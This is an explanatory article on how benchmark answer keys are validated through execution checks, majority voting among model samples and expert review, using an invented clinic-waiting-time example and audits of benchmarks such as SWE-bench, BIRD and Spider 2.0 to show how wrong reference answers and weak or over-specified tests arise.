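# How benchmark answers are validated by execution checks, majority voting and expert agreement

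## What a reference answer is and how it is checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model performs. For each question, the benchmark stores one correct answer, called the reference answer, and the reference answers together make up the answer key. A grader compares each of the model's answers with the key. The grader is usually a short program that looks for a match, though some benchmarks use a second language model as a judge. The score is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer.

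GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, scores answers by exact match with a key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate the parts of a benchmark: the ability its makers want to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for that ability (short word problems) and the metric (exact match). The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and finds that 81.3% use exact matching, with 40.7% using nothing else. Under exact matching, a model that answers correctly still loses the point if the reference answer is wrong.

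So it matters where the answer key comes from. In the same review, 43.3% of the benchmarks used new items written by hand, and 31.2% used items generated by language models. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that datasets built with domain experts can be very good but are slow and expensive to make, while synthetic data scales easily but is often unrealistic, redundant or off topic. Many builders compromise by having models draft the answers, then running a series of checks meant to catch the bad ones.

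### The four steps

The checks are easiest to follow in data analysis, where the draft is usually a program that computes an answer from a table. A full sequence has four steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution check | Several candidate programs for one question | The programs that ran, each with its output |
| Vote | The outputs of those programs | The winning answer and its share of the votes |
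| Dropping of unresolved questions | All questions, with their winners and vote shares | The questions whose winner meets a set threshold |
| Expert review | The remaining questions and winning answers | Accepted or corrected reference answers, and a figure for how often the experts agreed |

An execution check runs a candidate program and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing or fails stated tests. The candidates may come from several models or from one model sampled repeatedly. Taking the most common answer among one model's samples is called self-consistency, and the term also refers to the share of samples that give that answer.

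Builders choose among three voting rules. Under plurality, the most frequent answer wins, however small its share. A strict majority requires more than half of the votes, and unanimity requires all of them to match. The rule also affects how many questions the third step discards.

In the last step, two experts usually check each remaining question. They may each work out an answer without seeing the other's answer or a proposed one (independent annotation), or they may accept, reject or edit a proposed answer (verification of a shown answer). If they disagree, a third person or a discussion settles the case (adjudication). Builders often summarise the experts' agreement as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

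Human review comes last because experts' time is scarce. In *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark about plausible but faulty code completions, three software engineers reviewed only the samples that had already passed an execution check. This saves time, but the experts may never see what the earlier steps discarded.

### One question, taken through all four

In an invented example, a clinic keeps a table of ten visits with a column for waiting time in minutes. Eight cells contain 12, 18, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40 and 50. The other two are blank, which means nobody wrote the time down, according to a note. The benchmark question is "What is the mean recorded waiting time?" The eight recorded times add up to 240 minutes, so the right answer is 240 / 8 = 30 minutes.

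A model writes five programs. One tries to turn every cell into a whole number, hits a blank and crashes, and the execution check removes it. Of the four that run, three return 24 and one returns 30. The vote goes to 24, which has a plurality and also a strict majority: three of four valid outputs, or three of five if the crashed program counts as a lost vote. This benchmark asks for a strict majority, so the question stays. (A unanimity rule such as the one in K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, would have dropped it.)

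Two experts then receive the question, the table, the number 24 and one of the programs that produced it. The program correctly computes the mean by adding up the column and dividing by the number of visits. Both experts accept the answer, so 24 goes into the answer key.

It is wrong. All three winning programs treated the missing values as zero, so they computed 240 / 10 and counted two patients with no recorded wait as patients who did not wait. Different programs can make this same mistake. In pandas, a Python library for handling tables, a sum counts a missing value as zero by default, while a mean skips it, as the pandas guide *Working with missing data* explains. A program therefore returns 24 if it sums the column and divides by the number of rows, or if it fills the blanks with zero before taking the mean. A program that takes the column's mean without filling the blanks returns 30.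 All of these programs run without crashing, so the execution check rejects none of them.

The mistake is also realistic. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, planted missing values, outliers and other flaws in clean tables so that a naive calculation would give a wrong or undefined result. When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its performance fell by 59% on the flawed ones. Newer models are much stronger, so the figure is dated, but it shows that a model can write analysis code very well and still fail to recognize what a blank cell means.

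Researchers who later use the benchmark will mark the correct answer, 30, as wrong and give credit to a model that repeats the mistake.

### Reliability, validity, key error rate and yield

Reliability is whether repeated or independent judgements give the same result. By that standard 24 does well: three programs returned it, they would return it again tomorrow, and two experts accepted it. Validity is whether the result is the right one for the question asked, and there 24 fails. (Bean and colleagues write about construct validity, a wider notion, which concerns whether a benchmark's score supports claims about the ability behind it. A benchmark with a perfect key can still lack that.)

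Reliability is still useful. If five programs return five different numbers for a question with one right answer, at least four are wrong, and a builder learns this without knowing the answer. Voting works well against mistakes that differ from program to program, because they seldom coincide, but it doesn't help when most of the programs share a mistake. People can share mistakes too, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers who use models as judges that even high agreement "may reflect shared biases rather than valid judgment".

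Yield and key error rate describe a whole benchmark. Yield is the share of candidate questions that survive a filter. Key error rate is the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong, or whose wording allows no single right answer. Suppose the clinic question was one of 100 candidates, 60 survived all four steps, and 6 of those 60 have wrong answers or ambiguous wording. The yield is 60% and the key error rate is 10%. The clinic question counts toward both, because it survived all four steps but is one of the 6 faulty questions.

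Builders can calculate the yield from their own logs. The key's error rate is much harder to measure, because someone has to establish the right answers by another method. A low yield does not guarantee an accurate key, since accuracy depends on which questions the filter removed. *ConDABench* (2025), a data-analysis benchmark built from published articles and their data files, has a yield that is easy to interpret. Its pipeline produced working code for 1,420 of 2,398 question-answer pairs, or 59.2%. Most of the failures were worth removing, because either the article's claim did not follow from the data or the data had been updated since the article appeared.

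### Three kinds of bad item

The clinic question has a wrong reference answer, and answer keys written by people contain such errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used existing statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Manual review of the flagged questions confirmed two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. Other flagged questions were just hard or depended on an image.

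An ambiguous question is a different fault. Without the clinic's note and the word "recorded", a blank might mean that a doctor saw the patient at once. Both 24 and 30 would then be defensible, and no choice of reference answer would fix the question. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents that prepare data, describes a column whose definition did not specify the year. The agent reasonably chose 2009/2010, but the reference data used 2010/2011, and only about 40% of the values agreed.

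A grader can also reject a correct answer because of its form, even when the question and answer key are both sound. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, where the grader accepted $7 but marked $7.00 as wrong. In a physics example from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the grader gave it zero, although this equals the reference answer of (√6/18)P.

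Rejections of this sort are common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based graders accept are correct, but that these graders reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Better matching rules reduce these errors. For multiple-choice questions, the medical suite *Medmarks* (2026) uses a grader that accepts the option's letter, its exact text or both, and ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. Majority voting needs similar rules, because a script that counts "24", "24.0" and "24 minutes" as three different answers will split a majority.

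Wrong answers and ambiguous questions both count towards the key error rate. Rejected forms do not, because the key is right and the grader needs fixing. They are also the hardest of the three to find before release, because a reviewer has to read the models' responses as well as the questions and reference answers.

These categories are not always easy to tell apart. In ELT-Bench-Verified, one column's description was only "The GNP growth rate of the country". The agent returned 0.0441 for Aruba where the reference had 4.41, and all 178 of its values differed from the reference by the same factor of 100. One auditor could call that an ambiguous question and another a correct answer in a rejected form. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of models that query databases, counts a very similar case, 0.83 in place of 83%, as a right answer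 wrongly marked.

### Which steps benchmarks actually use

Benchmarks combine the four steps differently, and many leave out one or more. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 programming benchmarks and found that about 46% had gone through no quality check. Manual checking was by far the most common method, used for 45.8% of the benchmarks, and only 1.2% used code execution to check the data. The number of new benchmarks with some manual checking rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

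Among data-science benchmarks, *DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian et al., 2025) comes close to the full sequence. The researchers sample a model several times, run the code and, for questions without tests, apply self-consistency. Six authors then verify the results, and three cross-check the uncertain ones. In *TableEval* (2025), models draft free text instead of programs, and two annotators review each answer. *ReasonTabQA* (2026) gives each question to two annotators and calls in a third when they differ. In RADAR, experts write the programs that compute the answers and other experts review the code, so there is no vote.

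*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses model-written reference answers that no human has verified. It argues that the benchmark compares models with one another, and that errors in the key affect all models equally and so do not change the ranking. The clinic question is a counterexample, because a wrong key of 24 rewards models that treat blanks as zero and penalises those that skip them. Rankings also change in practice. Truong and colleagues at Stanford report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K after the invalid questions were revised.

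The ERI paper makes a better argument from the finding that smaller models outscored frontier models on fewer than 0.1% of items. If smaller models were repeating false reference answers that stronger models had corrected, such reversals should be more frequent. But this test misses false reference answers that the stronger models also give, because they then score well on those items too.

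## What running the code shows

The three clinic programs that returned 24 passed the execution check because the builder only looked for crashes. Much stricter checks are possible, but they need a reference to compare the output with, and that reference must also be correct.

### Five checks, from weak to strong

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Syntax errors, misspelled column names, failed type conversions | Any wrong calculation that finishes |
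| It returns a non-empty value of the right type | Filters that match no rows, a whole table where the question wants one number | Wrong values of the right type |
| A rerun gives the same value | Random sampling without a fixed seed, ties that the database breaks arbitrarily | Any mistake that repeats |
| It passes tests | Wrong outputs on the inputs in the tests | Faults on other inputs, and mistakes in the tests themselves |
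| It matches a slow brute-force program on small inputs | Faulty shortcuts, mishandled edge cases | Misreadings that both programs share, faults that appear only on large inputs |

The first three checks are easy to run because they don't require knowing the right answer. That also means they can't show whether 24 or 30 is correct, since both are numbers and both come out the same on every run.

The second check can also remove correct programs. Suppose someone asks which of the clinic's patients waited more than an hour, when the longest recorded wait is 50 minutes. The right answer is an empty list. A builder who rejects all empty output discards the correct program and may keep a wrong one that lists a patient.

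A test pairs an input with the output it should produce. For the clinic, the input might be a table with the times 10 and 20 and one blank, and the expected output a mean of 15. The faulty programs count the blank as zero, so they return 10 and fail. But to write this test, somebody first has to decide that the blank doesn't count, which is the decision the programs got wrong.

A brute-force program follows the problem's definition literally or tries every possibility. It is far too slow for large inputs, but it has few clever steps that could go wrong, so a faster program that agrees with it on many small inputs is probably sound. The last two checks are only roughly in order, because tests by a careful expert can be better evidence than a comparison with a brute-force program whose author misread the question.

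### How much a crash filter removes

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 25 run but give a wrong answer and 15 crash. Removing the crashes leaves 85 programs and raises the correct share from 60% to 60/85, or about 71%. The other 29% still give wrong answers. In general, if a share c of the programs is correct and a share x crashes, removing the crashes raises the correct share from c to c/(1 − x).

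The gain depends on x, which shrinks as models get better at writing code that runs. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) illustrates this with a system that turns questions into queries for Oracle databases. Grounding the model in the database's actual schema (its tables and columns) cut schema errors from an estimated 469 to at most 6. That left 13 queries that failed to run and 174 that ran but returned the wrong result, mostly because they computed totals over the wrong groups. A crash filter would catch 13 of these 187 failures, or 7%. If the 40 faulty programs in the example split the same way, only about 3 would crash, and removing them would raise the correct share from 60% to 62%.

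A reference query in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of questions about databases on the Snowflake platform, runs but is wrong. It should return a daily weather summary for July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The query creates the point with ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5). Jin and Zhu (2026) point out in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* that Snowflake's function takes the longitude first, so the query looks up weather in north-western Ukraine, more than 3,000 km away.

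Both numbers are valid as either a latitude or a longitude, so swapping them causes no error. A longitude above 90 would have become an impossible latitude, and someone might have noticed. A type check wouldn't help, since weather records have the same columns everywhere, and a rerun would repeat the mistake. A test with one made-up weather record inside the correct circle would have exposed the swap.

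Other mistakes of this kind are harder for a reviewer to spot because the output is nearly right. Jin and Zhu found four more reference queries in the same benchmark that convert an end date into a timestamp. Snowflake sets that timestamp to midnight at the start of the day, so the queries leave out anything that happened later that day.

### Correct code that fails to run

The calculation above assumed that every program that crashes is wrong, but a correct program can also crash if the test machine lacks a package it imports or has a different version of it. For example, pandas 2.0 removed DataFrame.append, once a common way to add rows to a table, so a program that used it correctly in 2022 fails on a current installation.

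Time limits can also make the filter discard correct programs. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote queries for the ALeRCE astronomy database, and the vast majority of execution errors were timeouts. A query that times out may be badly written, or it may be correct and need more time. If 5 of the 60 correct programs in the example time out, the filter removes 20 programs instead of 15, and 55 of the remaining 80 (69%) are correct. The filter may also keep a wrong program while removing a correct one, because a program that wrongly skips a slow step can finish in time when the complete program doesn't.

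These failures affect published scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, changed 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Scores rose most on tasks where earlier failures were due to software that had changed over time, mismatched resources or a faulty specification. Several tasks that no model had solved turned out to be solvable.

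Running a solution that is known to work before judging others is a sensible precaution. For its *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Benchmark builders can also log timeouts and missing packages separately from other crashes, then rerun the affected programs with more time or the right package.

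### UniCode: brute force, a vote and a model as adjudicator

Brute force is especially useful when no human has solved the problem. In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models create new competitive-programming problems by altering or combining old ones. Each problem needs test inputs with correct outputs, but a new problem has no trusted solution to produce those outputs. UniCode builds the tests in four steps.

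1. Models write generators for three sorts of input: random ones, adversarial ones that strain slow or careless code, and small corner cases. A verifier drops inputs that break the problem's stated limits. The final suite has 20 random, 20 adversarial and 10 corner cases.
2. A model writes several brute-force solvers, whose consensus gives the trusted outputs on small inputs. It also writes faster solvers. A fast solver stays in the pool only if it matches the trusted output on every small input.
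3. The remaining fast solvers run on the large inputs and vote. An output becomes the reference if it has a strict majority.
4. If no output has a majority, a strong reasoning model such as o4-mini compares the top two. UniCode accepts its choice if it is decisive and otherwise discards that input.

This method discards only the one input and keeps the problem's other tests. An earlier method, rStar-Coder, discards the whole problem unless a majority of solutions behave identically on all inputs.

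The fast solvers are necessary because brute force is too slow for long lists. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, when counting the out-of-order pairs in a list, a brute-force program can handle about 70,000 numbers in 50 seconds, while a fast one can handle 20 million in 5 seconds. Brute force can therefore check a fast solver's logic on short lists, but it can't supply the outputs for long ones. The benchmark allows three times the running time of the fastest validated solution, to avoid rejecting correct programs that are merely slower.

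Appendix B.1 of the paper reports what each step contributes. The researchers applied the pipeline to 80 problems from Test-Eval, a human-curated dataset with about 200 submissions per problem on average, each already labelled right or wrong. A good set of tests accepts the right submissions and rejects the wrong ones.

| Method | Right submissions accepted | Wrong submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
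| Vote among all fast solvers | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| Vote among solvers that passed the brute-force filter | 93.8% | 84.3% |
| Full pipeline | 94.5% | 86.0% |

The brute-force filter accounts for 7.1 of the 7.8 points gained in the first column. According to the paper, the filter helps because fast solvers often share a flaw, for example when they fall back on the solution to the old problem that the new one came from. The filter reduced the rate of these shared failures from 18.7% to 5.2%.

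The 94.5% that the paper calls "correctness" is the share of right submissions that pass every test for their problem. The share of right outputs is probably much higher, because a single wrong output is enough to fail all the right submissions to a problem. If wrong outputs caused all the rejections, and every problem had the same number of right submissions, about 4 of the 80 problems would contain at least one wrong output. Of the wrong submissions, 14% passed.

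The measurement also comes from existing problems that people had already checked, whereas UniCode's own problems are new. An ambiguous problem statement could cause the same error in the brute-force solver and the fast solvers. When the researchers examined 115 very hard tasks that every model had failed, they removed 9 for ambiguous demonstrations or flawed tests.

Adding tests doesn't solve this, because each extra test can catch a wrong program but can also have a wrong expected output and reject a correct one. On another 48 problems, suites of 10 tests accepted 97.9% of correct submissions and rejected 77.0% of wrong ones. With 120 tests, the figures were 91.7% and 90.0%.

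The method only partly carries over to data analysis. A brute-force program for the clinic would go through the visits one at a time and add up the waits. If its author skips the blanks, it returns 30 and eliminates the three faulty programs, but if its author counts them as zero, it returns 24 and eliminates the only correct one.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Many programming benchmarks use tests as the reference instead of a single stored answer, and any program that passes them counts as correct.

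Graders for database query benchmarks often run the candidate query and the reference query on a single database and compare the results, which amounts to one test. One example from the BIRD benchmark asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, and the reference query sorts the lap times as text. In text order 11:00 comes before 2:05, so the query goes wrong as soon as a lap takes ten minutes or more. The original data had no lap that exposed this error, so Jin and Zhu added one of 11:00.365 to make faulty queries return a different driver from correct ones. They needed changes of this kind for 6 of the 100 examples they reviewed.

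Using several databases makes such coincidences much rarer. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different questions in the Spider benchmark whose reference queries gave identical results on the database supplied with the benchmark. On a suite of databases designed to distinguish such queries, only 3 of the pairs (0.44%) still matched.

But the stricter suite also accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without knowing which ones the suite had accepted. They judged 17.7% of one model's accepted answers wrong and 15.1% of the other's. Of the rejected answers, they judged only 36.8% and 36.3% wrong. When an AI reviewer did not count a rejected answer as a real error, it mostly attributed the rejection to an underspecified question, artificial test data or a suspected fault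 in the reference query.

SWE-bench has the best-studied tests. It takes issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the issue and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the developers' own fix and should now pass, and others check that existing features still work. In 2024, OpenAI selected 500 tasks for a subset called SWE-bench Verified, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

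Developers wrote these tests to confirm one fix, so the tests may miss faults in a different one. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a model write additional tests and compared each patch with the developers' fix, known as the gold patch. In one issue, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn needed to handle missing values. One agent's patch drops missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two then differ in length. The patch passes the original test, where both x and y have missing values, but fails when only x has one.

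In two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified, the researchers found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had been counted as passing. Weak tests caused only some of these errors. The script that reads the test logs also misread entries that ran over two lines, and repairing it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its system first finds the lines of code that a fix affects and has a model write tests that reach them. A model then writes plausible but faulty versions of the gold patch, and whenever one of these passes, the system adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent, correct version fails, the system loosens the test responsible. Reaching more lines only slightly increased the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch, from 190 to 198. With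 the faulty versions, the number rose to 251, about half the benchmark.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, on 10 tasks.

The new tests also have faults, so this doesn't quite prove that one in five accepted patches was wrong. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the researchers manually found tests that required patches to match details of the gold patch, and corrected them by hand. Excluding those tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

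Even the paper's main example is debatable. The issue calls for the Django web framework to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text, and 25 patches that skip this conversion fail a new test with a non-text password. The patches do behave differently, but the issue, at least as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention non-text passwords.

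### Tests that reject correct code

Over-specified tests, which require something the task never mentions, were one of two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of these tasks.

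In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another function name fails before its behaviour is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description left out. For example, one developer's fix for the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, but the benchmark describes only one, so models that correctly fixed that one failed the tests for the other two.

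The 138 audited tasks were ones that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. This worsens the problem of over-specified tests, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply details that the tests require but the issue leaves out. A high score on such tasks may therefore partly measure memory. The tests for one Django task, for example, require a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled this parameter from a later version of Django.

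OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and others too weak. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers chose weak tests most often as the main problem, while the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%.

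Over-specified tests are hard to find automatically because a patch that fails may simply be wrong, whereas a wrong patch that passes proves that a test is weak. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged a task only if both answers were no. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flags 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

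In one flagged issue, a Django date field crashes when someone enters a huge year. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returns the values as entered, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

To check the flags, the researchers had a model loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test can let more patches through, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the flags are right, but it doesn't show that each newly accepted patch is correct. For one pylint task, the looser test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, so a patch that returned the wrong path /tmp/pylint would pass.

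## Majority voting among repeated samples of one model

The tests described so far need someone who can supply the right output. When nobody can, a benchmark builder may ask one model the same question many times and store the most common answer as the correct one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method to improve a model's answers, not to build answer keys. A model that picks its words partly at random can reason differently on each run, and the researchers expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single solution and 74.4% with the most common answer from 40 solutions.

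### From samples to a winner

A vote has five steps:

1. The builder samples k answers with the same prompt. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, must be above zero, or the samples will be nearly identical.
2. A script extracts the final answer from each sample. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. The script converts equivalent forms to one form, which is called normalisation.
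4. It counts the votes and applies a voting rule.
5. If the leading answers tie, a further rule decides.

The method used to extract answers from a model's outputs can by itself greatly change the accuracy of a majority vote. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, compared two extraction scripts on one small model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The simpler script accepted only answers inside a LaTeX box, so it found no usable answer in 36.5% of the outputs. The accuracy of nine-sample votes was 37.36% with this script and 54.92% with the better one.

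A majority vote should exclude samples without a usable answer. If every failed program returns "None" and the script treats that as an answer, "None" can win. Gui and colleagues found that in one collection where 22.64% of the outputs were invalid, counting all the invalid outputs as the same wrong answer changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

The voting rule matters most when no answer has more than half of the votes. Gui and colleagues give the example of a pool of 20 answers, 8 of them correct, from which a builder draws nine at random. The correct answer wins a plurality vote 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. It wins a strict majority only if at least five of the nine are correct, which happens 20.5% of the time in both cases. In the remaining 79.5% of draws, a strict majority vote selects the wrong answer if the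 wrong answers are all the same and produces no winner if they all differ.

Plurality voting finds more correct answers than strict majority voting, which more often leaves a question unresolved. Across 104 combinations of model and task, plurality was right more often by a median of 5.78 percentage points. Benchmark builders may still prefer a strict majority if they would rather discard a question than keep a wrong answer.

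An odd number of samples rules out ties only when there are two possible answers, since five votes can split 2–2–1 among three. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined votes of 50 samples and found ties in 7.5% of those on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and 0.8% of those on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Their script breaks ties by choosing the lowest answer, while Gui and colleagues choose at random. Either method is acceptable for estimating average accuracy. For an answer key, drawing more samples or dropping the question is safer, because a tie gives no reason to prefer one answer.

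### How formatting splits a vote

Suppose the clinic benchmark also asks "What share of the recorded waits were longer than 30 minutes?" Three of the eight recorded waits were, so the answer is 3/8, or 0.375. A program that counts the two blanks as visits with no wait returns 3/10, or 0.3. Seven samples give 0.375, 37.5%, 3/8, 0.38, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The first four are correct, allowing for rounding, but which answer wins the vote depends on how the script compares the samples.

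| The script compares answers as | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for 0.3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Exact numbers | 3 for 0.375 and 1 for 0.38 | 3 | Tie |
| Numbers rounded to two decimals | 4 | 3 | 0.38 |

A lemma in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that if a question has up to ℓ correct labels, a wrong label can win a plurality with as little as 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes. So if a script counts three forms of the correct answer separately, a wrong answer may win with just over a quarter of the votes.

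Rounding can also merge different answers. For example, 0.375 and 0.3 both become 0 when rounded to whole numbers. Rounding to two decimals can still split a vote between identical answers, because Python rounds 0.125 to 0.12 and most spreadsheets round it to 0.13. The builder can avoid much of this by stating the unit in the question, asking for more decimals than the answer key needs, and rounding all the answers in one script.

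Some builders use a model to group equivalent answers. A prompt in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tells the model to treat 0.75, 3/4, 75% and "three quarters" as one answer. Simpler scripts often delete the percent sign, so 37.5% becomes 37.5 and is not grouped with 0.375. *Tool-Augmented Hybrid Ensemble Reasoning with Distillation for Bilingual Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) lists other common failures, including decimal separators that differ between countries ("1,250" may mean 1250 or 1.25) and ambiguous notation for intervals and sets.

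### Five votes on a question with two answers

Assume that a question has only two possible answers and that each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among five is correct if at least three samples are:

P(majority correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct samples. For p = 0.7 they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%, so voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 84%. For p = 0.4 they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so voting lowers the chance from 40% to 32%.

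Adding samples makes the majority answer more likely to be correct when p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above one half, and less likely when p is below one half. With 25 samples, the majority has a 98% chance of being correct for p = 0.7 and a 15% chance for p = 0.4. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this threshold for the two-answer case.

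Here p is the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly, and models with the same average score can have very different values of p across questions. If a model scores 70% because p is 0.7 on every question, majority voting over five samples raises its score to 84%. If it always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always gets the other 30% wrong, its score stays at 70% however many samples the builder draws.

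### The vote margin

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. It only has to be more common than each wrong answer. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call the difference the vote margin:

vote margin = probability of the correct answer − probability of the most likely wrong answer

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If it gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the margin between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one is +0.2, and a large enough vote will almost certainly be right. If it gives a single wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the margin is −0.2, and a large enough vote will almost certainly be wrong.

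Li and Long also bound how fast this happens. Let u be the probability of the correct answer, v that of the most likely wrong one and m the number of possible answers. If u is larger than v, a plurality among b samples fails with probability at most

(m − 1) × (1 − (√u − √v)²)^b

For the model that gives the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each, this bound is about 9% with 100 samples and 0.3% with 200. If the model instead gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 20%, a similar bound shows that the correct answer wins a vote among 100 samples at most 3% of the time.

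The votes show how far apart the two leading answers are, but not which is correct. A 60–40 split looks the same whether the correct answer leads (a margin of +0.2) or trails (−0.2). In the clinic example, 24 received three of the four valid votes for the mean waiting time. If the model usually handles blanks in the way that produces 24, sampling a thousand more programs would only make 24 look more certain.

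Simulations suggest that real votes behave much like independent draws. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, the simulated votes reproduced nearly all the agreement seen in real votes where a wrong answer won. For GPT-4.1 models, they reproduced 81–93% of it on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. Differences between runs could account for the rest, since the GPT-4.1 samples came from many people who had each written their own prompts.

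### How often a wrong answer wins

Li and Long sampled nine solutions to each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. On the other problems where a wrong answer won, the correct answer never appeared, so no voting rule could have chosen it.

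These figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers cut off each solution at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and their script compared answers as cleaned-up text, so it may have marked correct answers as wrong if they were written in an unusual form. Both models are also weak by current standards.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether majority votes were more often correct when a larger share of the samples gave the winning answer. The data came from an assignment in a graduate computer science course. Each of 53 participants ran two models or two prompts on a set of questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question, for a total of 265,000 samples.

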